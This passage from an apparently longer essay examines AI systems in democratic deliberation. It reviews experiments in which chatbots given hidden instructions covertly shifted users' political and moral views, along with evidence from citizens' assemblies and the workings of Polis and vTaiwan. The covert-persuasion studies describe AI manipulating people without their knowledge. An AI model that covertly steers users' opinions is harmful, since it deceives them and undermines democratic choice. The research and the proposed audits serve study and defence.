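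Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to describe the chatbot as biased or as trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a long political conversation. To get a larger effect, a company would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, which would make the attempt easier to detect and might drive users away. Outside auditors could also compare a chatbot's answers over time to look for a new political slant.

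This is strong evidence against the fear that a small hidden instruction could quietly convert millions of people. The researchers note that the effect would probably have been even smaller on a more polarising issue, and that payment encouraged people to have more conversations than they normally would. However, the study may understate the danger because the chatbot's instructions were cautious, nobody had post-trained it to persuade, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive content. The researchers also cancelled a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small, so nobody knows how long it lasted. Even a small effect can decide a close vote, since 1 percentage point in a town of 20,000 voters is 200 people.

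### What follows for organised deliberation

The scarcity that protected these users largely disappears in an organised deliberation, though this is an inference, since none of these experiments took place in a citizens' assembly or a town consultation. People who accept an invitation to discuss retreat from the sea have come to talk about it, and if the organisers provide a chatbot, many will ask it about retreat at length.

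The equation above suggests that a biased adviser that participants consult for half an hour is a greater risk than an occasional slanted phrase. Reaching everyone with passing remarks would raise the average effect only from 0.034 to about 0.07 standard deviations, while a sustained discussion with everyone could produce an effect closer to 0.36.

A test that Velez and colleagues ran before the main experiment supports the inference. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. With some participants, the chatbot followed hidden instructions to present social media favourably, and with others it gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of covert persuasion on basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. The influence was covert in both cases, but in this test the researchers had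 set the topic.

Commercial pressure would also be weaker. A user who finds a chatbot biased can switch to another, but a participant may have no other way to contribute if the council has adopted one official system. That makes independent checks more important.

Deliberation, however, offers some protection against this influence. Participants hear from experts, opponents and each other, whereas the people in persuasion experiments heard only one side. Someone is more likely to recognise a false claim about the sea wall in a room of fifty people than in a private chat. These protections might cancel most of a model's influence, but we cannot tell from the experiments. They would be weaker if participants prepared by consulting the same chatbot separately at home.

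A system can influence a group even if its job is only to run the discussion. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 879 people, working in groups, decided how to divide money between charities. Language models facilitating the discussion changed how much some charities received, but did not bring the groups closer to agreement. Participants preferred having the facilitator and felt more included, although participation did not measurably improve. Their approval would therefore be a poor test of whether the facilitator influenced the result.

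The organisers could leave some months between the conversations with AI and the final vote, so that much of a one-off effect would fade. But the effect of good arguments would fade too, and residents might forget true things they had learned about the wall. A second discussion shortly before the vote, without the AI system, would let them test what they remember against each other's objections.

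### Changed opinions and changed goals

Nearly all of these experiments measure opinions about policies, not goals or values. Information seems to account for much of the models' success in changing opinions, so many of the shifts may be changes in belief that leave Jeffrey's $u$ unchanged. A shift of 20 percentage points in support for a policy is therefore not evidence of an equally large change in values, though it could still lead the town to adopt a new collective goal.

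Two experiments come closer to measuring values. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied people's inclination to follow moral rules even at a cost and their inclination to seek the best overall outcome. The researchers built one chatbot that reasoned from rules and another that reasoned from outcomes, and 124 people each discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of them.

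In half of the dilemmas a harmful act brought a large benefit, and in the other half the benefit was too small to justify it. Let $R_s$ be the share of harmful acts that a person rejects when the benefit is small, and $R_l$ the share they reject when it is large. The standard method estimates the two inclinations as

$$U = R_s - R_l, \qquad D = \frac{R_l}{1-U},$$

where $U$ is the inclination to judge by outcomes and $D$ the inclination to follow rules. For example, someone who rejects nine out of ten acts with a small benefit and four out of ten with a large one has $U = 0.5$ and $D = 0.8$.

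People moved towards the outlook of the chatbot they had talked to. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to judge by outcomes. Two weeks later the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues interpret this as a deep change, but the participants answered the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered their conclusions about particular cases without adopting a new moral outlook.

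A second experiment, with 274 Americans, looked for effects on topics that the chatbots had not been told to argue about. The rule-based chatbot made people more inclined to follow rules, and this inclination was associated with less support for ten of eleven new policies, including gun restrictions and compulsory vaccination. The outcome-based chatbot had no such indirect effect. These estimates assume that nothing else explains the link between people's moral inclinations and their policy views, and randomly assigning people to a chatbot does not guarantee that.

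In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) examined chatbots that were not set up to persuade anyone. They asked 200 Americans to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner does not want to live. Some participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend a decision or promote any value. Others read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma. Everyone then completed a questionnaire about what mattered to them.

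Compared with reading, all three chatbots shifted people's priorities by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations towards personal interests such as achievement and away from social ones such as caring for others. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading, which may explain some of the shift. The shift had almost disappeared by the next task, which participants did without AI.

An effect this brief is hardly a change of values in the sense that matters for Daniel or Elsa, but it could still affect a collective decision if people vote while it lasts. Residents who discuss retreat with a chatbot and vote in the same session might give their own house a little more weight, and their neighbours a little less, than they would the next morning.

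## Changes of opinion in citizens' assemblies

Citizens' assemblies set out to change minds. They give a small group of people time, evidence and contact with people who disagree with them, and then ask them what their town or country should do. Governments have used them without AI to reconsider goals as contested as Ireland's near-total ban on abortion. Their record provides a human benchmark for an AI system that helps a town revise its goals.

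### From the lottery to the vote

Governments have held more than 600 citizens' assemblies, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* by DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes them. Organisers usually hold two lotteries. The first selects people to invite, and the second selects members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region.

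Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, which met in 2022 and 2023, is typical of citizens' assemblies. Its chair describes it in *Reflections from the Chair* (Ni Shuilleabhain, 2026). The government set the topic, the prime minister nominated the chair, and parliament then stayed out of the assembly's decisions. The 99 members met for five full weekends, and anyone could watch the sessions online.

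Members read briefing materials, question experts who disagree with one another, and talk in small groups with a facilitator. They then vote on recommendations. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

The political scientist James Fishkin designed a variant, the deliberative poll, that is better suited to measuring change. It has the same lottery, briefings, experts and small groups, but the participants don't try to agree on anything. They fill in a confidential questionnaire before and after, and where possible a control group fills in the same questionnaires without deliberating. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the participants' average opinions before and after, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are those of the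 control group, the estimated effect is

$$(D_2 - D_1) - (C_2 - C_1).$$

The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway, for example because of something in the news that week.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with 844 voters who only answered the questionnaires. An advisory committee whose members held different views had checked the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against 47 proposals.

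Some opinions changed a great deal. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while Democratic opposition to the idea rose from 58 to 75 per cent. Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people whose parents brought them into the country illegally as children, rose from 36 to 61 per cent. Opinions in the control group hardly changed. The parties remained as far apart as before, however, on the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investments in infrastructure and renewable energy.

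In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) questioned the participants again ten months later. They combined the answers to the 26 most divisive questions into scores from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
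| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left on everything else, so the shifts did not all favour one party. But about 70 per cent of the shift on immigration had disappeared after ten months, and the lasting effects on policy opinions seem to have been close to zero compared with the control group. Participants still voted differently from the control group a year later, which the researchers attribute to greater political engagement.

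Fishkin and colleagues argue that this reversion does not matter for a public consultation, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for a decision a government can take the following month, but less convincing for a coastal town that would spend thirty years carrying out a retreat. If residents return to their old views within a year, the town will be pursuing a goal that most of them no longer hold. The town could guard against this by holding a second deliberation before doing anything irreversible.

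### Information, discussion and group pressure

The participants in Dallas had agreed to give up a weekend, whereas the control group had agreed only to answer questions, so the two groups may have differed in how open they were to changing their minds. An experiment in Tanzania avoided this problem by assigning people at random. After the country discovered large reserves of natural gas, *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 2,001 adults about what to do with the gas. The researchers showed 702 of them a balanced half-hour video, and also invited 401 of these 702 to a two-day deliberation in Dar es Salaam.

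The video alone taught people some facts about the gas but did not detectably change their average opinion on any of five policy topics. The video and deliberation together raised support for selling the gas abroad by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered support for handing out the revenue in cash by 0.29. Participants moved closer to the Tanzanian elite's views on cash payments but further from them on exports, which the elite favoured less than the public did, so they did not simply adopt the elite's views.

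In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, information was among the most effective ways for a language model to change opinions. The results probably differ because the models were used to argue for one side, while the video presented both. Balanced information can also move individuals in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged. So if a council's supposedly neutral chatbot moves most residents the same way, the council should find out why. The facts may favour one side, but the chatbot's selection of facts may also be biased.

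The Tanzanian experiment cannot show which part of the event mattered, since the participants travelled to Dar es Salaam, questioned experts and talked to one another. An earlier deliberative poll, the one by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues that found more alignment in people's preferences, gives slightly better evidence on this question. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* explains that 133 people around New Haven, Connecticut, received briefings on two local issues and discussed them in groups. Half of the groups started with the local airport and half with sharing tax revenue between towns. Halfway through, opinions on tax sharing had shifted sharply among those who had discussed it and not at all among the others, although everyone had received the same materials. Discussion had a smaller effect on opinions about the airport, probably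 because the main local newspaper had run 74 articles about it in a year, compared with seven that mentioned tax sharing.

Social pressure could still change people's opinions during discussion, but results from 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, show little sign of this. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that groups tend to move towards a more extreme version of their initial view, partly because members hear mostly arguments for it and partly because they want to fit in. In these polls, groups moved towards the nearer extreme in 45 per cent of cases and away from it in most of the rest. They moved towards the initial views of their male, richer or better-educated members slightly less than half the time. Opinions within a group became more alike in about 60 per cent of cases, but usually only slightly.

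In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues tested for such influence by assigning participants and facilitators to groups at random. Facilitators' own views had no detectable effect on participants' later opinions. The researchers also found no influence from fellow participants, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large effect. On cash payments, for example, the data are compatible with people moving more than halfway towards their group's starting view.

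*Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of transcripts from deliberative polls, links changes of opinion to well-reasoned arguments. This supports the view that arguments change people's minds more than social pressure does, though people may also find an argument well reasoned because others in the room accept it. Most of this evidence comes from polls in which participants answer confidentially and make no collective decision. Members of a citizens' assembly have to agree on recommendations, so they probably face more pressure to conform.

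In two deliberative events with 135 and 207 participants, people were generally unaware of having revised their opinions unless the change was drastic. This is awkward for any theory that depends on people steering their own changes of mind. Ammann's criterion, for example, requires that people course-correct, which they can hardly do if they haven't noticed that they are changing. Organisers could easily help by showing participants their earlier answers before the final vote and asking whether they stand by the changes.

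### Automated moderation

Large-scale deliberation needs many moderators, so researchers at Stanford built a video platform that works without them (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023, *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*). The software keeps a queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds, encourages quiet people to speak and intervenes when someone is uncivil. Before moving to the next proposal, it asks the group whether they have discussed the current one enough.

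In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues tested the platform in 2021 with 962 Americans, who discussed climate and energy policy in 104 groups, and a control group of 661 who did not deliberate. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many of the most divisive questions, Republican support for action rose from around 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more. Democrats became more willing to accept new nuclear power stations.

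A shift this uniform could reflect strong evidence or slanted briefing materials. We cannot use the control group to determine which, because its members did not receive the materials. The experiment also does not compare the software with human moderators.

In a Finnish experiment reported in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund randomly assigned 671 people to discuss drug policy and fuel prices in person with a human moderator, online with a human moderator, or online with automated moderation. People learned and changed their opinions in all three settings, with only slight differences between them. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that support for legalising cannabis rose and support for cutting fuel tax fell in each setting. The researchers recruited the 671 from a sample of 30,000 Finns, so participants can differ from the wider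 population even when the lottery is careful.

These results show that software can share out speaking time about as well as a person. They provide little evidence about systems with more influential roles, since the Stanford platform supplies only arguments the organisers prepared. By contrast, the language models that moderated discussions about charities changed how much money some charities received.

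### Ireland's two results

Ireland's constitution used to give the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, which made abortion illegal in almost all cases. Politicians had avoided the subject for years when an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge took it up in 2016. In April 2017, 87 per cent of members voted against keeping the provision in full, and 64 per cent supported allowing abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee then studied their recommendations, and the government published its plans for a new law before the referendum. In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to remove the ban.

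The assembly's main effect may have been to show politicians that ordinary people, after hearing both sides, would go further than most parties had dared to propose. It probably did not change public opinion, since most voters told exit pollsters that they had made up their minds long before the campaign.

In March 2024, voters rejected two amendments that also originated in an assembly, this one on gender equality. The first would have replaced the constitution's reference to the support that a woman gives the state by "her life within the home". The assembly had recommended a duty on the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. The government's wording committed the state only to "strive to support" care that family members give one another. Some disability campaigners objected that this promised them nothing and treated care as a family's private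 responsibility. The second amendment would have extended the constitutional definition of the family to "durable relationships", a phrase the government struggled to explain. The care amendment lost by 73.9 to 26.1 per cent and the family amendment by 67.7 to 32.3.

Nobody can know whether the assembly's own wording would have passed. The campaign was short, turnout was much lower than in 2018, and many people may have voted against an unpopular government. But the government could not credibly claim the assembly's authority for a text its members had not approved. The assembly had finished its work in 2021, so its members had no formal opportunity to accept or reject the changes. A town could avoid this problem by recalling its assembly to vote on the final wording, and it would need to do the same if an AI system edited the text.

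### France's climate convention

In 2019 the French government asked 150 citizens, chosen by lot, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron promised that their proposals would go "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. In June 2020 the citizens delivered 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends, and accepted the other 146.

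Ministers and parliament then weakened or dropped many of the convention's proposals. The convention had wanted the constitution to say that France "guarantees" the protection of the environment, but the two houses of parliament could not agree on the verb and the government abandoned the referendum. When the members met again in early 2021 to assess how the government had treated their proposals, they rated its response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

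An elected government is entitled to reject a proposal from 150 unelected people. The members' strongest complaint concerns the government's promise not to filter their work, because they gave up months of their lives relying on it. *The Impact of Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Machani, Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025), a study of climate assemblies in Belgium, Ireland and Sweden, also stresses political commitment. The government could have made a more modest promise that was easier to keep, such as answering every proposal in public by a fixed date and giving reasons for each refusal.

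A government that ignores an assembly can also lose the support of people who did not take part. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) gave Belgians different accounts of how a government had reached a decision. Support was higher than for an ordinary decision by politicians if the government had adopted an assembly's recommendations in full, but lower if it had not adopted them.

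### Who is left out

Even an assembly that the government obeys leaves out nearly everyone. In *When the People Speak* (2009), Fishkin describes this as a trilemma between political equality, mass participation and deliberation. By political equality he means that everyone's views count equally. He argues that efforts to achieve any two of these tend to undermine the third:

- A referendum offers equality and participation, but most voters have little reason to study the issue, since a single vote is so unlikely to decide the result.
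- Public meetings open to everyone offer participation and deliberation, but the people who attend tend to be more educated and more committed than the rest.
- An assembly chosen by lot offers equality and deliberation, but only to a few. In a town of 20,000, a resident has a 1 in 200 chance of a seat in an assembly of 100.

Automated moderation makes the trilemma less severe. If the whole town deliberated in groups of ten, it would need 2,000 moderators. Finding that many people would be impossible, but software could moderate the groups cheaply. Software would not make busy or indifferent residents attend, however, and if only enthusiasts came, the town would again lose equality.

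The philosopher Cristina Lafont takes this problem further in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). An assembly claims to speak for the public because its members resemble the public, but deliberation changes their opinions, so by the end they no longer think as the public does. Everyone else is asked to defer blindly to conclusions they have not had the chance to think through. More effective deliberation makes this problem worse. A Republican who did not attend the 2019 event in Dallas probably still wanted fewer refugees, and could fairly ask why the changed opinions of the few hundred people who did attend should stand in for their own.

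Fishkin and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that the results represent what the whole public would think under good conditions. This resembles the appeal to an idealised self, with the important advantage that real people did the thinking. But citizens would still have to accept a judgment they haven't made, on the grounds that they would have made it under those conditions.

Their second reply is that news coverage can spread the assembly's reasons so that others can judge them. This would answer Lafont if it worked, but the Tanzanian experiment found no sign that neighbours of people who watched the video or deliberated changed their views. A national campaign with wide coverage might have more effect.

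The third is to use automated moderation so that far more people can deliberate. This is the most direct answer, but nobody has yet tried it with a whole population. Austria took a smaller step by running the opinion-mapping platform Polis alongside its climate assembly.

Lafont would keep assemblies but use them to challenge laws and start public debates, leaving the decision to everyone. Ireland's referendums come close to this. Voters could hear the assembly's reasons and the objections to them, and they were free to vote no, as they did in 2024.

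There is little evidence on whether people outside an assembly accept its decisions. DemocracyNext cites polls showing that people like the idea of assemblies. In a 2020 survey of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, an average of 77 per cent thought it important for governments to create them. But approving of assemblies in general is easier than accepting a recommendation to give up one's own street. The Belgian experiment measured only perceived legitimacy, and its participants had no home at stake.

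### What an AI system would have to match

Good assemblies let people on opposing sides check the information before participants see it. Nobody can do this when a chatbot writes a new answer for each resident, so the council needs other safeguards. Besides keeping a public record of the chatbot's answers, it could restrict the chatbot to material that both supporters and opponents of retreat have approved. Participants should also be able to put the same questions to human experts who disagree with each other.

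The system's neutrality needs a test that does not depend on people's impressions. In Dallas, more than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but people are poor at noticing influence from a language model. It would be better for the council to follow the Tanzanian method and assign several AI systems, including some with known leanings, to groups at random, then compare the groups' opinions afterwards. If those opinions depend on which system a group got, the town should not treat the result as its own judgment. Some groups should work without AI, because the systems might all share a bias.

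Residents also need time to talk to each other. A private conversation with a chatbot can supply information, but it gives people no practice in answering a neighbour who will lose her house. *Deliberative Reason and the Effect of Minipublic Configurations* (2025) compared 22 assemblies and similar bodies and found better reasoning where organisers combined early group-building activities with long deliberation. A system that produces an agreed text in an afternoon may lose some of the benefits of the slower process.

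Finally, the council should say before the process begins what it will do with the result, and residents who did not take part should be able to reject it. For a decision as hard to reverse as retreat, that means a public vote on the exact wording, after a campaign in which both sides have time to make their case.

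## Mapping opinion with Polis in Taiwan and elsewhere

Polis is an open-source platform that Austria ran alongside its climate assembly. Anyone with the link can take part in a few minutes, while a citizens' assembly requires much more from a few people. Polis maps opinions, which is the least influential of the five roles for an AI system. It uses only people's votes, not the meaning of the statements, so it needs no language model. But its developers had to decide how to group participants and rank statements, and those decisions affect what a public appears to want.

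### From votes to a map

Suppose the coastal town uses Polis to ask residents what should happen to the seafront. The council is the convener, meaning it calls the consultation, sets the question and decides whom to invite. It starts the conversation with its own statements, such as "Nobody should have to leave before a new home is ready." Residents see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone else's. The developers left out replies to make it harder for individuals to take a conversation off topic.

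Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include the platform's makers, describe in *Polis* what happens to the votes:

1. The software puts them in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people have not voted on every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven.
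2. It reduces the table to two dimensions with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a map, close to others who vote alike.
3. It corrects for people who voted on only a few statements, who would otherwise land near the centre because most of their row consists of averages. If there are $C$ statements and a person voted on $C_p$ of them, the software multiplies their distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$. Someone who voted on 25 out of 100 moves twice as far out.
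4. It divides the points into groups with a method called k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest group centre. It tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that best separates them.
5. It ranks the statements by their support across the groups.

A two-dimensional map cannot show all the differences in how people voted. In a Taiwanese conversation about Uber, the two dimensions captured about 28 per cent of the variation in votes, so two people who are close together on the map may still disagree about a lot.

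### Ranking statements by support across groups

A council is likely to read the statements at the top of the ranking as the town's shared goals. Their position depends on a score for what the developers call group-informed consensus. According to The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit behind the platform, the software estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a statement, then multiplies these estimates:

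$$C(s) = \prod_{g} \frac{A_g(s) + 1}{N_g(s) + 2}$$

Here $A_g(s)$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with statement $s$, and $N_g(s)$ is the number who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody in the group has voted.

Suppose 100 residents fall into a group of 80 and a group of 20, and all of them vote on two statements.

| | Supporters in the group of 80 | Supporters in the group of 20 | Total | Score |
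|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 76 | 4 | 80 | 77/82 × 5/22 ≈ 0.21 |
| Statement B | 52 | 13 | 65 | 53/82 × 14/22 ≈ 0.41 |

Statement B scores almost twice as high despite having 15 fewer supporters. The developers intended this because they wanted to counter the tyranny of the majority. A small group that unites against a statement can keep its score low, however popular it is with everyone else.

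That is a value judgement, and it conflicts with the idea that each person's view should count equally. One more supporter in the small group would raise statement B's score nearly four times as much as one more in the large group. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) point out that, for a given number of supporters, the score is highest when the groups contribute equal numbers of people, or as near to equal as their sizes allow, rather than equal shares of their members. A third statement with the same 65 supporters as B would score 0.54 if they were all 20 members of the small group and 45 of the 80 in the large group. Remesh, a similar platform, instead uses the lowest level of support in any group. Statement B, with 65 per cent support in both groups, would therefore rank above the third statement, which has 56 per cent in the larger one.

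The protection for minorities also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it had split the same 100 people into two halves, each containing 40 members of the large group and ten of the small one, statement A would have 40 supporters in each half and score 0.62, while B would have 33 in one half and 32 in the other and still score 0.41. The ranking would reverse without anyone changing a vote. If the software does not identify the families on the lowest street as a group, perhaps because they vote like their neighbours on most other questions, the formula gives them no special protection.

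The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* acknowledges that there is no one right way to find the groups. Blair and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter, using data from the 2007 French presidential election in which 2,836 voters said which of 12 candidates they approved of. Forty-seven per cent approved of François Bayrou, a centrist whose supporters came from across the political range. The Polis method ranked him eleventh and put Arlette Laguiller first, although her support was narrower and more concentrated.

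Their own proposal does without a single division into groups. It looks at every pair of people who support a statement and adds up how much they disagree about everything else:

$$B(s) \propto \sum_{i,j \in s} d_{ij}$$

The sum covers all pairs of supporters $i$ and $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the share of statements on which the two voted differently. A statement scores well if it has many supporters who usually disagree with each other. This method ranked Bayrou first. It also involves a judgement, because it counts a disagreement about the colour of the benches as much as one about whether to retreat.

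### vTaiwan and the Uber consultation

Polis owes much of its reputation to Taiwan. In the spring of 2014, protesters in what became known as the Sunflower Movement occupied the country's parliament for about three weeks and demanded a review process before it approved a trade agreement with China. Members of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of civic-minded programmers and other volunteers, helped the protesters broadcast and document the occupation. The government took an interest in g0v's methods, and a cabinet member, Jaclyn Tsai, began attending its meetings. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, co-written by g0v contributor and later digital minister Audrey Tang, describes how the community then built vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on disputed policies.

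In 2015 vTaiwan considered whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan. The facilitators invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and paid for Facebook advertisements to reach people of different genders and from different regions. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed about half of these as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The software also dropped people who had cast fewer than seven votes, leaving 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

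The participants fell into two groups, one for Uber and one against. Opponents complained of lax regulation, risks to the public and unfair competition with taxis. Supporters preferred Uber's service and thought its drivers safer. But both groups wanted fair regulation and wanted drivers to carry liability insurance. Nearly everyone, including the taxi drivers, saw a chance to improve transport in general.

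The wording of the statements mattered a good deal. Members of the anti-Uber group tended to reject the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that the taxi service could be better. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed this, and they are probably right, because few pollsters would have thought to test both versions. This dependence on wording also means that common ground becomes visible only if somebody writes a statement that reveals it.

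Polis was one stage in a longer process. In *Conversation Networks*, Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025) stress that open discussions beforehand help people produce good statements, and that facilitated meetings afterwards turn the statements with broad support into practical recommendations, which officials then translate into policy. A vote for "fair regulation" leaves open what licence an Uber driver should hold or how many cars the company may run, so the people in the later meetings, and then the officials, had to settle such details. Blair and colleagues credit Polis with informing Taiwan's national policy on ride-hailing, which seems fair.

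The Uber case is weaker evidence about revising goals. Both groups already considered safety a top priority but disagreed about whether Uber's drivers were safer and whether existing rules were enough. In Hall's terms, they agreed on instruments, such as compulsory insurance, for a shared goal. The coastal town's residents face a harder problem if some want to save the houses and others the community.

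### How much vTaiwan achieved

According to *Plurality*, vTaiwan had about 200,000 users at its peak and held detailed deliberations on 28 issues, 80 per cent of which (about 22) led to legislative action. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) credits it with contributing to 26 pieces of legislation. The numbers are compatible, since one consultation can affect several laws. Neither measures how much the consultations changed what the government would otherwise have done. If a ministry had already planned to require insurance, for example, that requirement would still be counted.

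The figure of 200,000 may also be misleading. People Powered's 2025 *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* gives it as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020. Subscribing to a list is much easier than deliberating, and the Uber conversation kept the votes of only 1,238 people.

Participation fell when the pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings. The process also relied heavily on volunteers, covered a narrow range of mostly technological issues, and did not require the government to respond. Taiwan's official platform, Join, does require officials to answer any proposal that gathers enough support. Roughly half the population has used Join at some point.

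By 2025, vTaiwan had five to seven active volunteers and no direct government support. Its events drew about 50 people on average, most of them highly educated and between 20 and 40 years old. The coordinator, Peter Cui, told People Powered that the group had no concrete figures on how many policies its work had directly shaped. It looks instead for indirect signs, such as whether officials mention its discussions or invite it to further consultations. The National Human Rights Commission included some of the group's feedback in its recommendations on a draft AI law.

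A town that adopted Polis because of vTaiwan's early record would therefore need to copy more than the software, because in its best years vTaiwan also had ministers who wanted the results and volunteers with time to spare.

### A workshop on regulating AI

On 20 December 2024, 44 people met in Taipei to discuss how Taiwan should regulate AI. Before the meeting, 104 people, including some of the 44, had voted online on statements in Polis, and the software sorted the voters into five opinion groups. The organisers used ChatGPT to summarise what distinguished the groups and picked the five statements that had divided online voters the most. Participants rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard from people with different views, and rated it again.

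Fifty-three per cent of participants changed their answers on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and the average moved slightly further against disclosure, from −0.03 to −0.34. The average on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes became more favourable, rising from −0.17 to 0.69, but opinions remained almost as spread out as before. The fewest people, 30 per cent, changed their answers on whether the market should deal with AI's effects on industry.

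Yang and Bachmann interpret the results as a sign that deliberation reduces polarisation and builds consensus, but the evidence for this is limited. The participants were self-selected, and there was no control group like the ones in Fishkin's polls. Participants could also see everyone's votes on a screen in real time. Yang and Bachmann acknowledge that this may have drawn some of them towards the prevailing view, and suggest secret voting when the stakes are high.

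The workshop used the map well. Instead of just announcing the statements everyone liked, the organisers spent the evening on the ones that divided people and recorded how opinions changed. A Polis vote alone shows a person's position at one moment, but does not show whether it is a considered change of mind or a first reaction.

### Adding summaries by language models

The workshop's use of ChatGPT is typical of how vTaiwan now works. Volunteers give a language model the statements that each Polis group accepted or rejected, and ask it to identify the values, concerns or assumptions behind them. They also use models to summarise face-to-face discussions, and participants then vote on whether the summaries are accurate.

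Inferring the values behind people's votes means interpreting opinions as well as mapping them, and the votes often contain too little information for that. A resident who rejects "We should leave the lowest street" may love the street, which is a value, or may simply distrust the flood forecast, which is a belief. A model given only the vote has to guess. Roy and colleagues want AI in public conversations to refuse tasks that require subjective judgements about what other people feel or want, and to keep to organising data and pointing out patterns. Guessing the values behind a group's votes seems to be one of the tasks they want AI to refuse.

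Asking participants to check the summaries is a sensible safeguard, but the members of each group should have the final say on their own group's summary. If everyone votes on every summary, a majority could approve an inaccurate account of the minority's reasons.

Smaller changes can also distort what participants say. At one event the volunteers had AI remove offensive or emotional wording from participants' statements. One statement contained a word for "driver" that can also mean a person who withdraws cash for money launderers. The AI replaced it with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused local participants. The volunteers have found these tools less reliable in Traditional Chinese, and human reviewers now check the output. Without this check, people may vote on a statement that its author would not recognise.

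### The developer's choices

Taiwan is one of many places that have used Polis. A German left-wing movement, Aufstehen, asked more than 33,000 supporters what it should stand for, and the AI company Anthropic used the platform to draft principles for a language model. Nobody keeps an index of Polis conversations, so Gelauff (2026) searched the web for them. The resulting paper, *It Takes Three to Converse*, analyses 119 conversations that each had at least 100 voters and together drew almost 6.9 million votes.

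The developer set the software to look for between two and five groups in every conversation, so it cannot show that a public is united or that it has more than five camps. It reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a number. Journalists and researchers often present such a result as a discovery about the public, although the software would divide even a fairly harmonious town into at least two groups.

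The groups can also depend on when votes arrived and when the software processed them, because the software updates its previous map with new votes instead of starting again. This saves computing time and keeps the map from changing abruptly. The published data do not include the earlier maps, and Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the votes. Recalculating from the final votes gave the same number of groups in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the new numbers are better. If a resident doubts the council's report, nobody can verify it from the published votes.

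A third choice concerns which statement each person sees next. The software draws statements at random, but gives some a much better chance than others. A statement's weight is

$$\left[\, a\,(1-p)\,(1+E)\,\left(1 + 8 \cdot 2^{-S/5}\right) \right]^2$$

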